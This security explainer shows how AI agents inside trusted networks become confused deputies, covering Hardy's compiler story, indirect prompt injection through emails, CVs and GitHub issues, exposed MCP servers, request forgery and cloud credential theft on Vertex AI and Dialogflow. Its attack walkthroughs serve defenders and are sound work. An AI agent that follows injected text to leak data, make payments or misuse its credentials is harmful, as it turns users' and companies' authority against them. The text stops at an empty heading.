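# Ambient authority and confused deputy risks when AI agents run inside trusted networks

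## What are ambient authority and a confused deputy?

In computer security, ambient authority is authority that a program uses without selecting it for the specific request. A deputy is a program that acts for others and holds authority from more than one source. It becomes a confused deputy when someone gets it to use that authority for a party or purpose the authority was not granted for. The two problems tend to occur together because a program that cannot specify which permission it is using can easily use the wrong one.

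Engineers ran into the problem on shared computers in the 1970s. It has come back with AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that read or change things outside the model. Companies run these agents inside their own networks, often under accounts with broad access. An employee who cannot open the payroll database may be able to get an agent to open it, and a stranger may be able to do something similar by sending an email that the agent reads.

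In access control, a principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority counts in an access decision. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization decides whether to allow it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) insist on separating the two, because knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may carry it out for a particular person.

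### Hardy's compiler

The phrase "confused deputy" comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a short October 1988 article by the systems designer Norm Hardy. Hardy tells a story that he calls nearly true, with inessential details changed. It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers to many customers at once.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory named SYSX. Users could run the compiler and optionally name a file to receive debugging output. The engineers also wanted to know which language features people used, so they had the compiler write statistics to a file named STAT, also in SYSX. They marked the compiler with a "home files license", which let it write files in its home directory, SYSX.

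SYSX also held Tymshare's billing information, in a file named BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and requested write access. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had a license for SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing information, and Tymshare lost it.

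Nobody had broken into anything, and every component had worked as designed. Hardy considers several checks that Tymshare could have added to the compiler and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write output to other directories, but people had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but that name did not exist yet when the programmers wrote that part of the compiler, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might well want output there. It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and the programmers would have to update the list of forbidden names and release a new version of the compiler whenever another one appeared.

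Hardy says the output code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the engineers added the license. The edit that caused the fault was far from the code that failed. To catch the fault, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and even then, Hardy says, it is not clear what they should have done. Changing the operating system's general rules was no better a fix. Each clause that opened a new category of files created holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke programs that had worked. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

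Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. The user who started it lent it their own authority to write files, and the license gave it authority over SYSX. The programmers meant the compiler to use the license for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority to use for a given file. It requested each file by name, and the operating system granted the request if either authority was enough.

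To fix the compiler, Tymshare's engineers added a system call (a request that a program makes to the operating system) for "switching hats", which let the compiler choose one of its two authorities before opening a file. If it chose the user's authority and then asked for BILL, the operating system would refuse. This worked for the compiler, but some of Tymshare's other applications needed more than two authorities. For example, a program that works for two customers and also keeps its own records has three. Programs also held kinds of authority unrelated to files, the engineers saw no obvious way to generalise the call, and the changes spread through the system. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are single references that both name a file and permit its use.

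### Authority that nobody selects

*Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, defines ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". For example, when a Unix program opens a file, it calls open() with the file's name but does not choose a credential to present. The request either succeeds or fails. The paper compares this to a world without keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone deemed worthy. A person in that world never has to decide which permission to use, but also has no way to indicate on whose behalf they are acting.

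Part of the problem is that naming a resource is separate from having permission to use it. Anyone can type "BILL", but typing it grants no permission. In the Tymshare story, the name came from the user, the permission came from the engineers' license, and the compiler's request was the first place the two were combined. Miller and colleagues locate the failure there, where permission from one party is applied to a resource that another party named. They argue that systems built on access control lists, in which each resource has a list of who may use it, cannot avoid this separation. The permission is stored with the resource, so a program has to refer to the resource by a name that carries no permission.

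Cutting permissions limits how much damage a confused deputy can do, but it does not stop the confusion. The compiler in Hardy's version did have more access than it needed, since its license covered a whole directory when it needed only one file. If the engineers had limited the license to STAT, the billing information would have survived, but a user could still have named STAT as the debugging file and destroyed the statistics. Hardy notes in a parenthesis that STAT needs protection too. The compiler needs its access to STAT, and the problem is that it can use that access for the wrong purpose.

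Letting a program choose which authority to use does not remove all the risk. After the hat-switching repair, a programmer could still pick the wrong hat, or write code that tried each hat until one worked. Miller and colleagues similarly warn that someone who tries every key on a ring to open a door is still at risk of becoming a confused deputy. To avoid this, the program has to keep track of what each authority is for.

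### How AI agents fit the pattern

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He et al., 2026) describes an agent as a loop. The model receives the user's request, a record of the steps so far and any stored memory, and produces an action, often a tool call with specific arguments. The result of that action becomes part of the record for the next step. The paper's running example is a cooking assistant that searches for a recipe, checks the pantry and orders what is missing.

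Agents need accounts, and a service account is an account for software rather than a person. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* says that an application that authenticates as a service account can access everything that the account may access.

They also need credentials to send with their requests. A token is one such credential, and its scopes define what access it permits, such as reading files or sending email. Many tokens are bearer tokens. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the standard for using bearer tokens on the web, specifies that any party that holds one can use it.

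The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. With it, a developer can give an agent access to a calendar or a company database, for example, without building a new interface each time. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and donated it about a year later to an industry consortium under the Linux Foundation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

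An agent's tool call closely resembles a call to open(). The model writes the name of a tool and some arguments, such as a customer number, and the surrounding software usually holds the token and attaches it. The model therefore chooses the action but not the authority behind it, so the authority is ambient from the model's side even when every call carries a token. Surapani and colleagues note that the user who asks, the component that picks the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may be four different entities.

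Unlike Hardy's compiler, an AI agent can take instructions from prose. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or operator did not give. In direct prompt injection, the text comes from the person using the agent, as when a customer tells a support agent to ignore its operator's rules and explain the company's confidential pricing method. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in content the agent reads. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the CV for interview.

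Some instructions in outside content are legitimate. If a user asks the cooking assistant to follow a recipe from a website, the agent should use the recipe's oven temperature, even though a stranger wrote it. Siu and colleagues therefore call something indirect prompt injection only if the instruction comes from a source that the system has not authenticated and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The second condition requires a judgement about purpose, and they consider automating that judgement accurately an open problem.

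David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". Unlike a database engine, which can keep instructions and data separate, a language model predicts what comes next from a single run of text, with no built-in boundary between what the developer asked for and what a stranger wrote. On this view, developers can repair a classical confused deputy, but they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of confusion in a language model.

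### The formal condition

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, states the condition for a confused deputy precisely. Call the requester U and the deputy D, and let a privilege be a pair (o, r), meaning permission to perform operation o on resource r. A confused deputy occurs when

1. U does not hold (o, r);
2. D does hold (o, r);
3. U sends D a request;
4. as a consequence of that request, D performs o on r.

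For Tymshare, U is the user, D is the compiler, o is writing and r is BILL. All four parts hold.

Taken literally, though, the condition is too broad. The compiler also wrote to STAT when people ran it. A user without access to SYSX could not write to STAT, but the compiler could, and nobody would call it confusion when the compiler did so as a result of the user's request. Gallo refines the condition by considering whether the request designated the target and whether the requester was entitled to *cause* the action, even if not to perform it directly. The user did not name STAT, so writing the statistics counts as the compiler's own housekeeping. A customer who pays through a payment gateway cannot operate the bank's systems but is entitled to cause the payment, so the gateway is acting on a legitimate delegation. Overwriting BILL with debugging text fails both tests because the user chose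 the target and had no right to cause the overwrite.

The phrase "entitled to cause" is important here, but with agents there is often no record of what it covers. Surapani and colleagues point out that a user who writes "triage these tickets" has expressed a goal without listing which tickets the agent may change, whom it may write to or when its permission ends. The model infers a chain of operations from the goal, and software has nothing exact to check those operations against.

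### Whose rights get borrowed

People use "confused deputy" for two rather different failures of AI agents.

In one, a user with few rights uses the agent's greater rights. Siu and colleagues describe an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee has no permission to read the human resources database, but the agent does, for administrative work. If the agent runs the query, it gives the employee data they could not have obtained alone. This is Hardy's story with a database in place of a file. The system can identify the employee, and the formal condition applies unchanged.

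In the other, an outsider's text causes an agent to act with a legitimate user's rights. Surapani and colleagues work through an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains instructions to do something else, such as forward data or start a payment. The agent passes these instructions to a second agent that handles finance, but drops the read-only limit. The payment or email service then receives a valid credential and carries out the action. It can authenticate its caller, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

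Whether the formal condition covers the inbox depends on who U is. If U is the user, the condition can fail at its first part, because people may generally forward their own mail, and in that case the agent did nothing the user wasn't allowed to do. If U is the outsider, the condition is met, because the outsider has no access to the mailbox, while the agent has access and acts on the email as a request. The inbox is therefore a confused-deputy case only if whoever wrote the text counts as a requester, even though that person never logged in and the system may not know they exist.

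Papers disagree on whether indirect prompt injection is a confused deputy attack. Siu and colleagues list it as a separate attack and reserve "confused deputy" for cases involving an authenticated user with too few rights. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) instead defines the confused deputy as an agent with legitimate authority that injected content redirects toward an attacker's goal. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) applies the term to any privileged component that attacker-controlled input causes to misuse its authority. Surapani and colleagues call prompt injection a variant of the confused deputy and list three differences from the compiler case: a probabilistic model now makes the choice, the authority is spread over people, operators and services, and the hostile request arrives inside a document instead of as an explicit call.

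The broad usage seems reasonable, since in both failures the deputy applies one party's authority to another party's wishes. But the two failures call for different checks. Comparing the request with the employee's own permissions would stop the salary query but not the forwarded mail, because the user has permission to forward it. Gallo's model has the same limit. An injected instruction to delete files cannot be a valid continuation of a request that carried only the authority to summarise one document, but the model gives no ground for refusing it if the request also carried authority to delete files.

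One way to treat the outsider as a requester is to drop a model's privileges to a party's level while it processes information from that party. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have only the stranger's rights. David C credits this rule to an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

The two failures can also occur together. If an agent reads outside mail and runs under a service account with broader rights than any of its users, an outsider can send a message that leads the agent to use rights that neither the outsider nor the user has.

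## What can an agent reach because of where it runs?

An agent's reach is everything it can read or change without passing a further check. Some of that reach comes from the agent's account, and some comes only from where the agent runs. Many internal services use location-based authorization, which allows a request because of the network address or machine it comes from. If an agent runs at an approved address, these services accept its requests, including any prompted by a stranger's email.

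### How an address becomes a permission

The smallest trusted location is a single computer. Every computer has an address, localhost, that leads back to itself. A developer can set a program to accept connections only at that address, and may then skip the login because no other machine can connect. But any program running on that computer can connect, including an agent.

Companies also grant access by network location across larger areas. A private subnet is a range of internal addresses that outsiders cannot reach directly, and an internal wiki or database may accept any caller in that range. A VPN (virtual private network) gives a remote employee's laptop an address inside the company network. The employee logs in to the VPN, but the services behind it may require no further authentication. An address allowlist works across the internet. For example, a supplier's system might accept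 any request from a customer's office. The machines in an office often share one public address, so the supplier cannot distinguish the payroll clerk's computer from the agent's.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares a trusted network to an airport. Passengers go through security once, and after that everyone at the boarding gates counts as trusted. The guide calls this area an "implicit trust zone", and the checkpoint cannot apply any more rules to people inside it. An agent running inside a company network is already past the checkpoint, but it may be taking instructions from someone outside who was never checked.

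### The OpenClaw gateway

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their messages, calendars and development tools. A program called the gateway controls it. By default the gateway accepts only local connections, and it also requires a password or token. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (26 February 2026) traces a serious flaw to the assumption that local connections were safe. The designers probably did not consider that a web browser runs on the user's own computer, so code in a stranger's web page can make local connections too.

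OpenClaw's gateway limited password guesses from remote connections but neither limited nor logged local ones. It also approved new local devices automatically, without the user confirmation it normally required. In Oasis Security's demonstration, a page on an unrelated website guessed the password, connected with administrator permissions and exchanged messages with the agent. The user saw no sign of this. An attacker could have had the agent search private messages, copy files or run commands on any connected device. OpenClaw's developers rated the flaw high severity and released a fix, version 2026.2.25, in less than 24 hours.

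OpenClaw had authentication, but the exemption for local connections weakened it. Guessing a long random token would still have been impractical, but an attacker might have guessed a human-chosen password in seconds or minutes.

MCP's security guidance tells servers to check which website a connection comes from. Without that check, a malicious site can use DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat a private program as part of the site. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases, gave users no way to check the host before version 0.25.0, according to Averlon's *CVE-2026-11624*. That version added a setting, but the default still allows every host, with a warning at startup, so that existing installations keep working. A leftover line of code also kept one older type of connection open to any website, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-9739* (2026).

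### What an agent finds inside

The table lists common kinds of internal service and the check that is absent when a service relies on location alone.

| What the agent can reach | What it could do there | Absent check |
|---|---|---|
| Internal web pages, such as wikis and administration panels | Read staff documents or change settings | A login that ties the request to a person |
| Databases open to a whole subnet | Read or alter records | Whether the person behind the request may see or change those records |
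| Build systems, which turn source code into running software | Read code or start a build that changes a product | Whether the requester may change that product |
| Other agents' tool servers | Use the accounts connected to those servers | Who is calling, before the server attaches its own credentials |
| Model servers, which run language models for other programs | Run a model at the owner's expense | Any login |

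Tool servers are the newest of these, and they can give an agent access to the others. An MCP server offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. *Breaking the Control Plane*, a talk abstract from the TROOPERS security conference, describes MCP servers that link agents to ticketing systems, source code, build systems and internal interfaces, often with production credentials. Developers frequently set these servers to accept connections on every network the machine belongs to, and rarely assess them as infrastructure.

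Some of these servers are "privileged proxies", a term used in *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* by the cloud security company Wiz. They require no authentication from callers, but they use stored credentials to connect to a database or another service and return the result. One server that Wiz found on the open internet returned a named person's retirement account balance. Another let anonymous callers list and query every database connected to a business analytics platform. Because the stored credentials are valid, the database records no failed login. When an agent calls such a server, one deputy is acting through another, and neither has to establish whose request it is.

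Model servers often become reachable by mistake. Ollama, a program that runs language models on a user's own computer, accepts only local connections by default, but the security organisation SANS describes accidental exposure to the wider network as very common. SANS has also recorded scanners looking for such servers.

### How many tool servers are open?

The best count comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They collected 28,715 unique candidates from two search engines for internet-connected machines, sent each one MCP's opening message, and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these and found one false positive.

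Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication. Another 2,312 required a fixed token or key, and 2,428 used OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise one service to act on their account at another.

Other scans produced higher percentages, partly because they measured different things. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) confirmed 640 servers in July 2026, tested 414 and found that 91.8% of those lacked OAuth. But a server that requires a fixed key also lacks OAuth. About 70% of the servers in the larger study lacked OAuth, although only 41% were open to everyone. The set of servers also changes quickly. About three days after one of Padilla's scans, 41.6% of the servers in it had disappeared. In 2025 the security company Knostic found 1,862 servers. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports that the company checked 119 of them by hand and that all 119 listed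 their tools without authentication.

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counts only servers that answered without authentication. Censys found 12,520 on 28 April 2026, four days after it began scanning, and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Some of that increase probably came from the scanner's improving coverage. Judging by the names of their tools, 1,056 of the April servers offered direct database queries and 687 offered control of a computer system.

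A server can list a tool that does not work, or that asks for a credential when called. Censys called no tools and warns that many of the servers may be experiments. Wiz called some, but avoided any that could change or delete data. About 70% of the exposed servers it examined gave an anonymous caller their full list of tools, 42% returned real data and 10% exposed a sensitive system, but Wiz does not say how many servers these percentages cover. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers they had found, and most were tests or demonstrations. One was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, with more than 5,000 records of names, phone numbers and addresses.

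This is partly because the first version of the MCP specification did not require authentication for remote servers. The March 2025 revision introduced OAuth but still lets developers leave authentication out, so a server that supports OAuth may not use it. Wiz partly blames old software, because nearly all the servers it found used the original version. Censys, however, found that 89.4% of its open servers reported the March 2025 version. The scanners may have proposed different versions when they connected, which would have affected which versions the servers reported.

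All these scans ran from the public internet, so they missed the servers on private networks, which matter most for an agent inside a company. Knostic acknowledges that there may be many more of these. Zhou and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot enter a company's internal network, but an attacker can reach it through an agent inside that reads outside text. Developers also have less reason to add a login where they expect only colleagues to connect, so the share of servers without one may well be higher on internal networks.

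### Server-side request forgery

Server-side request forgery is an older form of this problem in web development, in which someone gets a server to make a request from its own trusted position. For example, if a website previews links by fetching whatever address a visitor enters, the visitor can enter the address of a page on the company's private network. The visitor's own computer could not open that page, but the server can, and it may return the contents. The visitor chooses the target by name, as the user did with Hardy's compiler, but here the server has permission because of its location on the network.

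GCVE's *CWE-918*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a server that does not do enough to ensure its request goes to the expected destination. The entry links to 6,723 known vulnerabilities. Attackers often target the metadata service, an internal cloud address where a program can get credentials.

The flaw has now been found in MCP servers from organisations with little in common. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports fixes by Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, had reported all five flaws. JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched content, but only one checked each address against a list of approved sites. The other fetched any address the caller supplied. JPMorgan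 had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller.

Mohiuddin had argued in May 2026 that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. The five cases support that, but Mohiuddin went looking for the flaw, so they don't show how common it is. By October, according to Mohiuddin, five US federal MCP servers still had unresolved findings.

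Request forgery is harder to prevent when an agent has a browsing or fetching tool. A link preview service, for example, has no reason to visit internal pages, so its developers can block them. But an employee may want an agent to read the internal wiki and a public website in the same task, so blocking internal addresses would break legitimate work.

The attacker also no longer needs a connection to the vulnerable server. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), which presents a method for finding flaws in MCP servers, assumes an attacker who relies on prompt injection and never calls the server directly. An outsider's request can therefore reach a server that has no route from the internet. *MCP Security Considerations* (Syed, 2026), a draft of security guidance, accordingly tells developers to treat every tool argument as untrusted.

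Agents can also do more with the response. In conventional request forgery, the attacker sometimes can't see any of the internal page and has to infer what happened. Padilla, for example, inferred that a server was contacting a metadata service because its reply took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. An agent can read the internal page, follow its links and send the contents elsewhere with another tool.

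### Approved destinations

A company can use an outbound allowlist, a list of the destinations an agent may contact, to stop the agent from sending data elsewhere. This is also location-based authorization, but it depends on where the connection goes instead of where the agent runs. It treats an approved address as safe for any data and any purpose.

Attackers can also use many of the destinations an agent is approved to reach. Censys recounts a May 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs on GitHub, a site where developers store and publish code. The researchers put instructions in an issue, a public comment on a project. An agent connected to a user's GitHub account read the issue and revealed information about the user's private projects. An allowlist containing only GitHub would not have prevented this, because both the instructions and the private data were on GitHub.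 Stopping the leak would have required checking whether data from a private project could go into a public one.

An approved address can also get a new owner. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that OX Security examined 15,465 MCP servers listed in public directories and found some at expired domains and others behind consumer tunnels, services that give a private computer a public address. Anyone can register an expired domain, and if a company's allowlist still includes it, the company's agents can send data to the new owner.

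An approved site can also redirect a request to a different address. *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), says Google's MCP Toolbox cleaned up user-supplied values but did not safely control redirects. Google's fix checks the IP addresses that the software actually contacts against allowed and blocked ranges.

An allowlist is still useful because it stops an agent from sending data directly to an attacker's own server. It works best when the network enforces it. JPMorgan's allowlist applied to one tool but not another, whereas a firewall would have covered both.

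### The case against trusting location

Google's BeyondCorp is the best-known attempt to stop granting access based on network location. Ward (2014) argued in *BeyondCorp* that once an attacker gets through a company's outer defences, the privileged internal network is relatively easy to reach. Google responded by removing the need for a privileged network and moving its internal applications to the internet. Google (2019) later gave three principles for this approach: the network someone connects from does not determine which services they can use, access depends on what Google's systems know about the person and the device, and those systems authenticate, authorise and encrypt every request.

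*BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that grants access to applications based partly on the state of the user's device. An inventory collects information about each device from more than 15 sources, such as whether it has the latest security updates. A program uses this information to assign the device a trust tier. Each application has a minimum tier, and a device can use the application only if its tier is at least as high. The gateway in front of the application gets the decision from a central service, which also considers the user's credentials and the access policy. A laptop that lacks a minor update might lose access to some applications, and a stolen laptop loses access to all of them.

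The change took a lot of work. Google started with rules that copied its old address-based ones and replaced them gradually, after simulating the effect on real traffic. The simulation turned up services that Google had supposedly shut down but that were still running with no clear purpose. An agent on the old network could have reached services like these without anyone noticing. Under the new system, a typing error in the inventory could lock an employee out, and it became harder to explain why the system had refused a request.

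Rose and colleagues turned similar ideas into general guidance for NIST on zero trust, the principle that a system should never grant trust implicitly and should keep re-evaluating it. They write that "network location alone does not imply trust", so a request from inside the company has to meet the same security requirements as one from outside. Location can still count as one piece of evidence among several. Permission to use one resource does not automatically extend to another, and each session should carry only the privileges its task needs. NIST also wants access checks placed as close as possible to each resource.

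Rose and colleagues, writing for NIST, expect most companies to keep perimeter defences such as firewalls alongside zero trust. They credit firewalls with blocking attackers from the internet, but consider them less useful against attacks that start inside the network. Google also kept using network segmentation, which divides a network into parts and restricts traffic between them. It could move an untrustworthy device to a quarantine network with few resources, and it kept laboratory equipment on separate networks.

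Segmentation is particularly useful for agents because it does not depend on the model's judgement. If the agent's machine has no route to the payroll database, directly or through another server, the agent cannot open it, whatever instructions an email contains. *Otto Support*, the security company Bishop Fox's account of request forgery in MCP, recommends segmentation along with checks on each destination. But if the agent needs payroll data for some of its work, the company has to leave a route open, and the network cannot distinguish a proper query from one that an outsider prompted.

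BeyondCorp checks the device and its user. An agent that runs on an employee's fully updated laptop and uses that employee's login can therefore pass every check while carrying out someone else's instructions.

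## What can an agent reach because of the account it runs under?

An agent can do whatever its account permits, even on a network that grants no privileges based on network address. Often nobody chose those permissions with the agent in mind. They may come from the machine the agent runs on, the developer who built the agent, or a connection someone set up years ago for another purpose.

### Where an agent gets its credentials

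In the cloud, an agent often gets its authority from a service account attached to its virtual machine, a simulated computer that the customer rents. According to Google Cloud's documentation, when a customer gives the account a role (a bundle of permissions), every application on the machine gets those permissions. Each machine can have only one attached account, but many machines can share the same one. Suppose a company installs an agent on a machine where a reporting program already uses the attached account to read the sales database. The agent can then read that database too.

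Programs get the account's tokens from the metadata service. In its original form, this service requires no password because only software on the machine can reach it. packetmischief.ca's *Amazon EC2 Credential Exfiltration* (2023) quotes Amazon's warning that "potentially any software running on the instance" can view the data. This is location-based authorization again, but here running on one machine gives a program a token that works across the company's cloud.

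AWS, Amazon's cloud business, later added a second version of its metadata service, which requires software to open a session before it can read any data. This stops many forged requests, because an attacker who can only choose which address a server visits usually can't open a session. But an agent that can run code on the machine can open one like any other program.

On a developer's computer, an agent may use the developer's login. Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, a guide to its agent platform, has developers log in once and store the credentials for their programs to use. An agent tested this way has the developer's permissions, which may be much broader than the finished product needs.

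Developers also paste passwords and access keys into an agent's definition while testing, and leave them there when the agent is deployed. Microsoft (2026) lists this among ten common mistakes in building agents, because anyone who can read the definition can copy them. It recommends keeping passwords and keys in a vault and supplying them through environment variables, settings a program receives when it runs. This keeps them out of the definition, but code running inside the agent may still be able to read them.

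Agents that work with outside services, such as a customer database run by another company, often hold integration tokens that stay valid for months or years. Anyone who steals such a token gets the same access, as attackers did with customers of Salesloft's Drift chatbot in 2025. The access also tends to grow. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, describes servers that request more permissions with each new feature and keep them all when features are removed. Microsoft warns about unused connections and agents whose owners have left the company.

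### Permissions and scopes

An agent with a token can perform only the actions that both the account's roles and the token's scopes allow.

Google Cloud gives an example of each limit. In the first, a machine has the broadest scope, covering all of Google's cloud services, but its account has only three roles, so programs on the machine can do only what those roles allow. In the second, the account has full control over stored files, but the machine's scope is read-only. By default, programs using Google's standard software on that machine can read the files but not change them.

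Google no longer recommends relying on scopes for this. It calls the scopes set on a machine a legacy method, notes that they don't apply to some kinds of request, and advises customers to set the broadest scope and control access through roles. This is simpler to manage, but the scope won't limit the damage if someone gives the account too broad a role.

Google attaches a default service account to many new virtual machines. Depending on the organisation's settings, that account may automatically receive the Editor role, which lets it change most things in a project (Google's unit for grouping a customer's cloud resources). Google has switched off the automatic grant by default for organisations created after 3 May 2024, and strongly recommends that older ones switch it off.

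### One agent for 200 employees

Suppose a company has 200 employees and one agent that answers questions about the company's files. Every employee can open 100 general folders, and each of the ten departments has 50 private folders. Each of the 190 permanent employees can also open their own department's private folders, for a total of 150. The other ten employees are temporary workers who can open only the general folders.

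To be useful to everyone, the agent's account has to open every folder that any employee can open:

100 + (10 × 50) = 600 folders.

The agent's account has every access right that any of the employees has. If nothing checks who is asking, a temporary worker can use the agent to read all 600 folders instead of 100, and a permanent employee gains access to 450 folders belonging to other departments.

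The company's rules allow 29,500 combinations of a person and a folder (190 × 150 plus 10 × 100). The agent makes 120,000 possible, about three quarters of which the company never approved.

An agent's combined permissions can also exceed what any one person is allowed to do. Many companies let one employee add a supplier and another approve payments, so that nobody can invent a supplier and pay it. An agent that helps both employees needs both permissions, so one person could use it to do both jobs.

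The same thing can happen with a single user and several tools. *MCP-38* points out that someone who manipulates an agent gains the combined access of all the tools loaded at the time. An agent with one tool that reads private files and another that sends email can email those files, even if nobody intended that combination.

Some products deliberately give an agent one fixed set of permissions. Glean, which sells AI search and agents to companies, lets an administrator attach a service credential to an agent, which then runs with the same permissions for every person who uses it. One reason is that outside services can then record the agent's actions under its own name instead of the user's. The administrator chooses the permissions and who may use the credential, so a small agent for a single team could be quite safe. If 200 people with different rights used the agent, the company would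 need to limit it to the rights of whoever is asking, or accept that every user gets the combined rights of all 200.

### Google's Vertex AI

For the 2026 study *Double Agents*, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a malicious agent. They deployed it in an environment they controlled on Vertex AI Agent Engine, Google's cloud service for running agents. The agent ran under an account that Google creates and manages for each project. Google calls this account a "service agent", though it is an ordinary software account with no AI model. One of the malicious agent's tools obtained the account's credentials from the metadata service and returned them to the researchers.

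With these credentials, the researchers could list every storage bucket, or file container, in the customer's project and read the files inside. The agent did not need any of those files. The researchers could also download copies of the software that runs Google's service, which were off limits to ordinary customer accounts. Some of the files they found mentioned another internal Google bucket, but the credentials did not work on it.

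The token's scopes also covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not narrow them. But by default the account had no permission to use those services, so the scopes alone gave no access to anyone's mail. If an administrator had later granted that permission, the scopes would not have blocked the agent from using it.

The researchers wrote the malicious agent themselves. Tricking a benign agent into leaking its credentials would have been harder, and perhaps impossible if the agent had no tool that could reach the metadata service. But a benign agent on the default settings would have run under the same account, with the same access to every bucket.

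Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts the service uses, and recommended that customers supply their own service account with only the permissions the agent needs. According to Unit 42, Google confirmed that other controls prevent the default account from changing the software Google supplies to customers.

Shparaga and Hasson (2026), in *Double Agent*, had already examined the same default account for the security company XM Cyber. They found that any of a customer's own users could take it over if they had permission to update an existing agent. By changing the code of one of the agent's tools, such a user could obtain the account's token and read every chat session, the agents' stored memories and the project's storage buckets. Google's platform did not check whether the user was entitled to the account's rights. For a custom service account, Google's setup guide tells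 whoever deploys the agent to get a role that permits them to use that account.

Shparaga and Hasson found a second route in Ray on Vertex AI, a service that spreads machine learning work across several computers. A user with the read-only Viewer role could get full control of the main machine and then take the token of a different Google-managed account. That token could read and write data in several services, including the project's storage. The account had too many permissions, including one to issue tokens for other accounts, but the token's narrow scopes blocked that one. In the Unit 42 study, the scopes were broad but the account lacked the permissions to use them.

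Shparaga and Hasson say both routes rely on a confused deputy. The label fits fairly well, since Google's platform runs a user's code with rights that the user does not have. Google replied that the services were "working as intended" but forwarded the report to its product team. That position is reasonable for the Agent Engine, because someone who can rewrite a program can normally do whatever the program can do. It is harder to defend for Ray, since few administrators would expect a role called Viewer to let someone change data.

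Google now offers a separate identity for each agent. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* says that an agent can access its own logs, sessions and memories by default, along with a model to run on. Its tokens also work only in the environment where the agent runs by default, so a thief who copies a token to another computer can't use it there. This restriction doesn't help if an email persuades the agent to misuse its access, because the agent is still using the token in the right environment.

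Customers have to choose to give an agent a separate identity. Otherwise, the agent runs under the default Google-managed account or a service account that the customer supplies, according to Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents*. Even with a separate identity, Google's logs record the agent but no user when the agent acts on its own authority.

### One edit permission, many agents

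Separate permissions do not isolate agents that run in the same environment. Dialogflow CX is a Google platform for building customer service chatbots, and its Code Blocks feature lets developers add their own code to a chatbot. An administrator could restrict a developer to editing one chatbot. But *Rogue Agent*, published in July 2026 by the data security company Varonis, found that all of a project's chatbots that used Code Blocks ran their code in one shared environment.

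In Varonis' demonstration, code added to one chatbot replaced part of the shared system that ran code for all the chatbots. An attacker could then have read customers' conversations with any of these chatbots and made the chatbots send messages, including requests to re-enter a password. The attacker would have needed only permission to edit the first chatbot. The chatbots weren't isolated from each other, and the shared system wasn't protected from the code it ran. The customer's logs didn't record the replacement.

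The shared environment could also contact the internet freely, even when the customer had set up a perimeter around its cloud resources to stop data from leaving, and it exposed a metadata service that returned a token for one of Google's own accounts. That account had few privileges, so the token was of little use by itself.

Varonis reported the problem in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and a full one in June, and Varonis knows of no attacks before then. The attack required permission to edit a chatbot, so an anonymous outsider could not have carried it out (The Hacker News, 2026). The likely attacker would have been a malicious employee or someone who had taken over a developer's account.

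Tenable (2025) describes an earlier flaw in Dialogflow that is closer to Hardy's compiler. Some of the platform's tools ran under a Google-managed account with broad permissions. Someone who could edit a tool could give it the name of a cloud program that they had no permission to run, and the tool would run it with the account's permission, just as the compiler used its own authority to write to BILL when a user named that file.

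### Amazon and Microsoft

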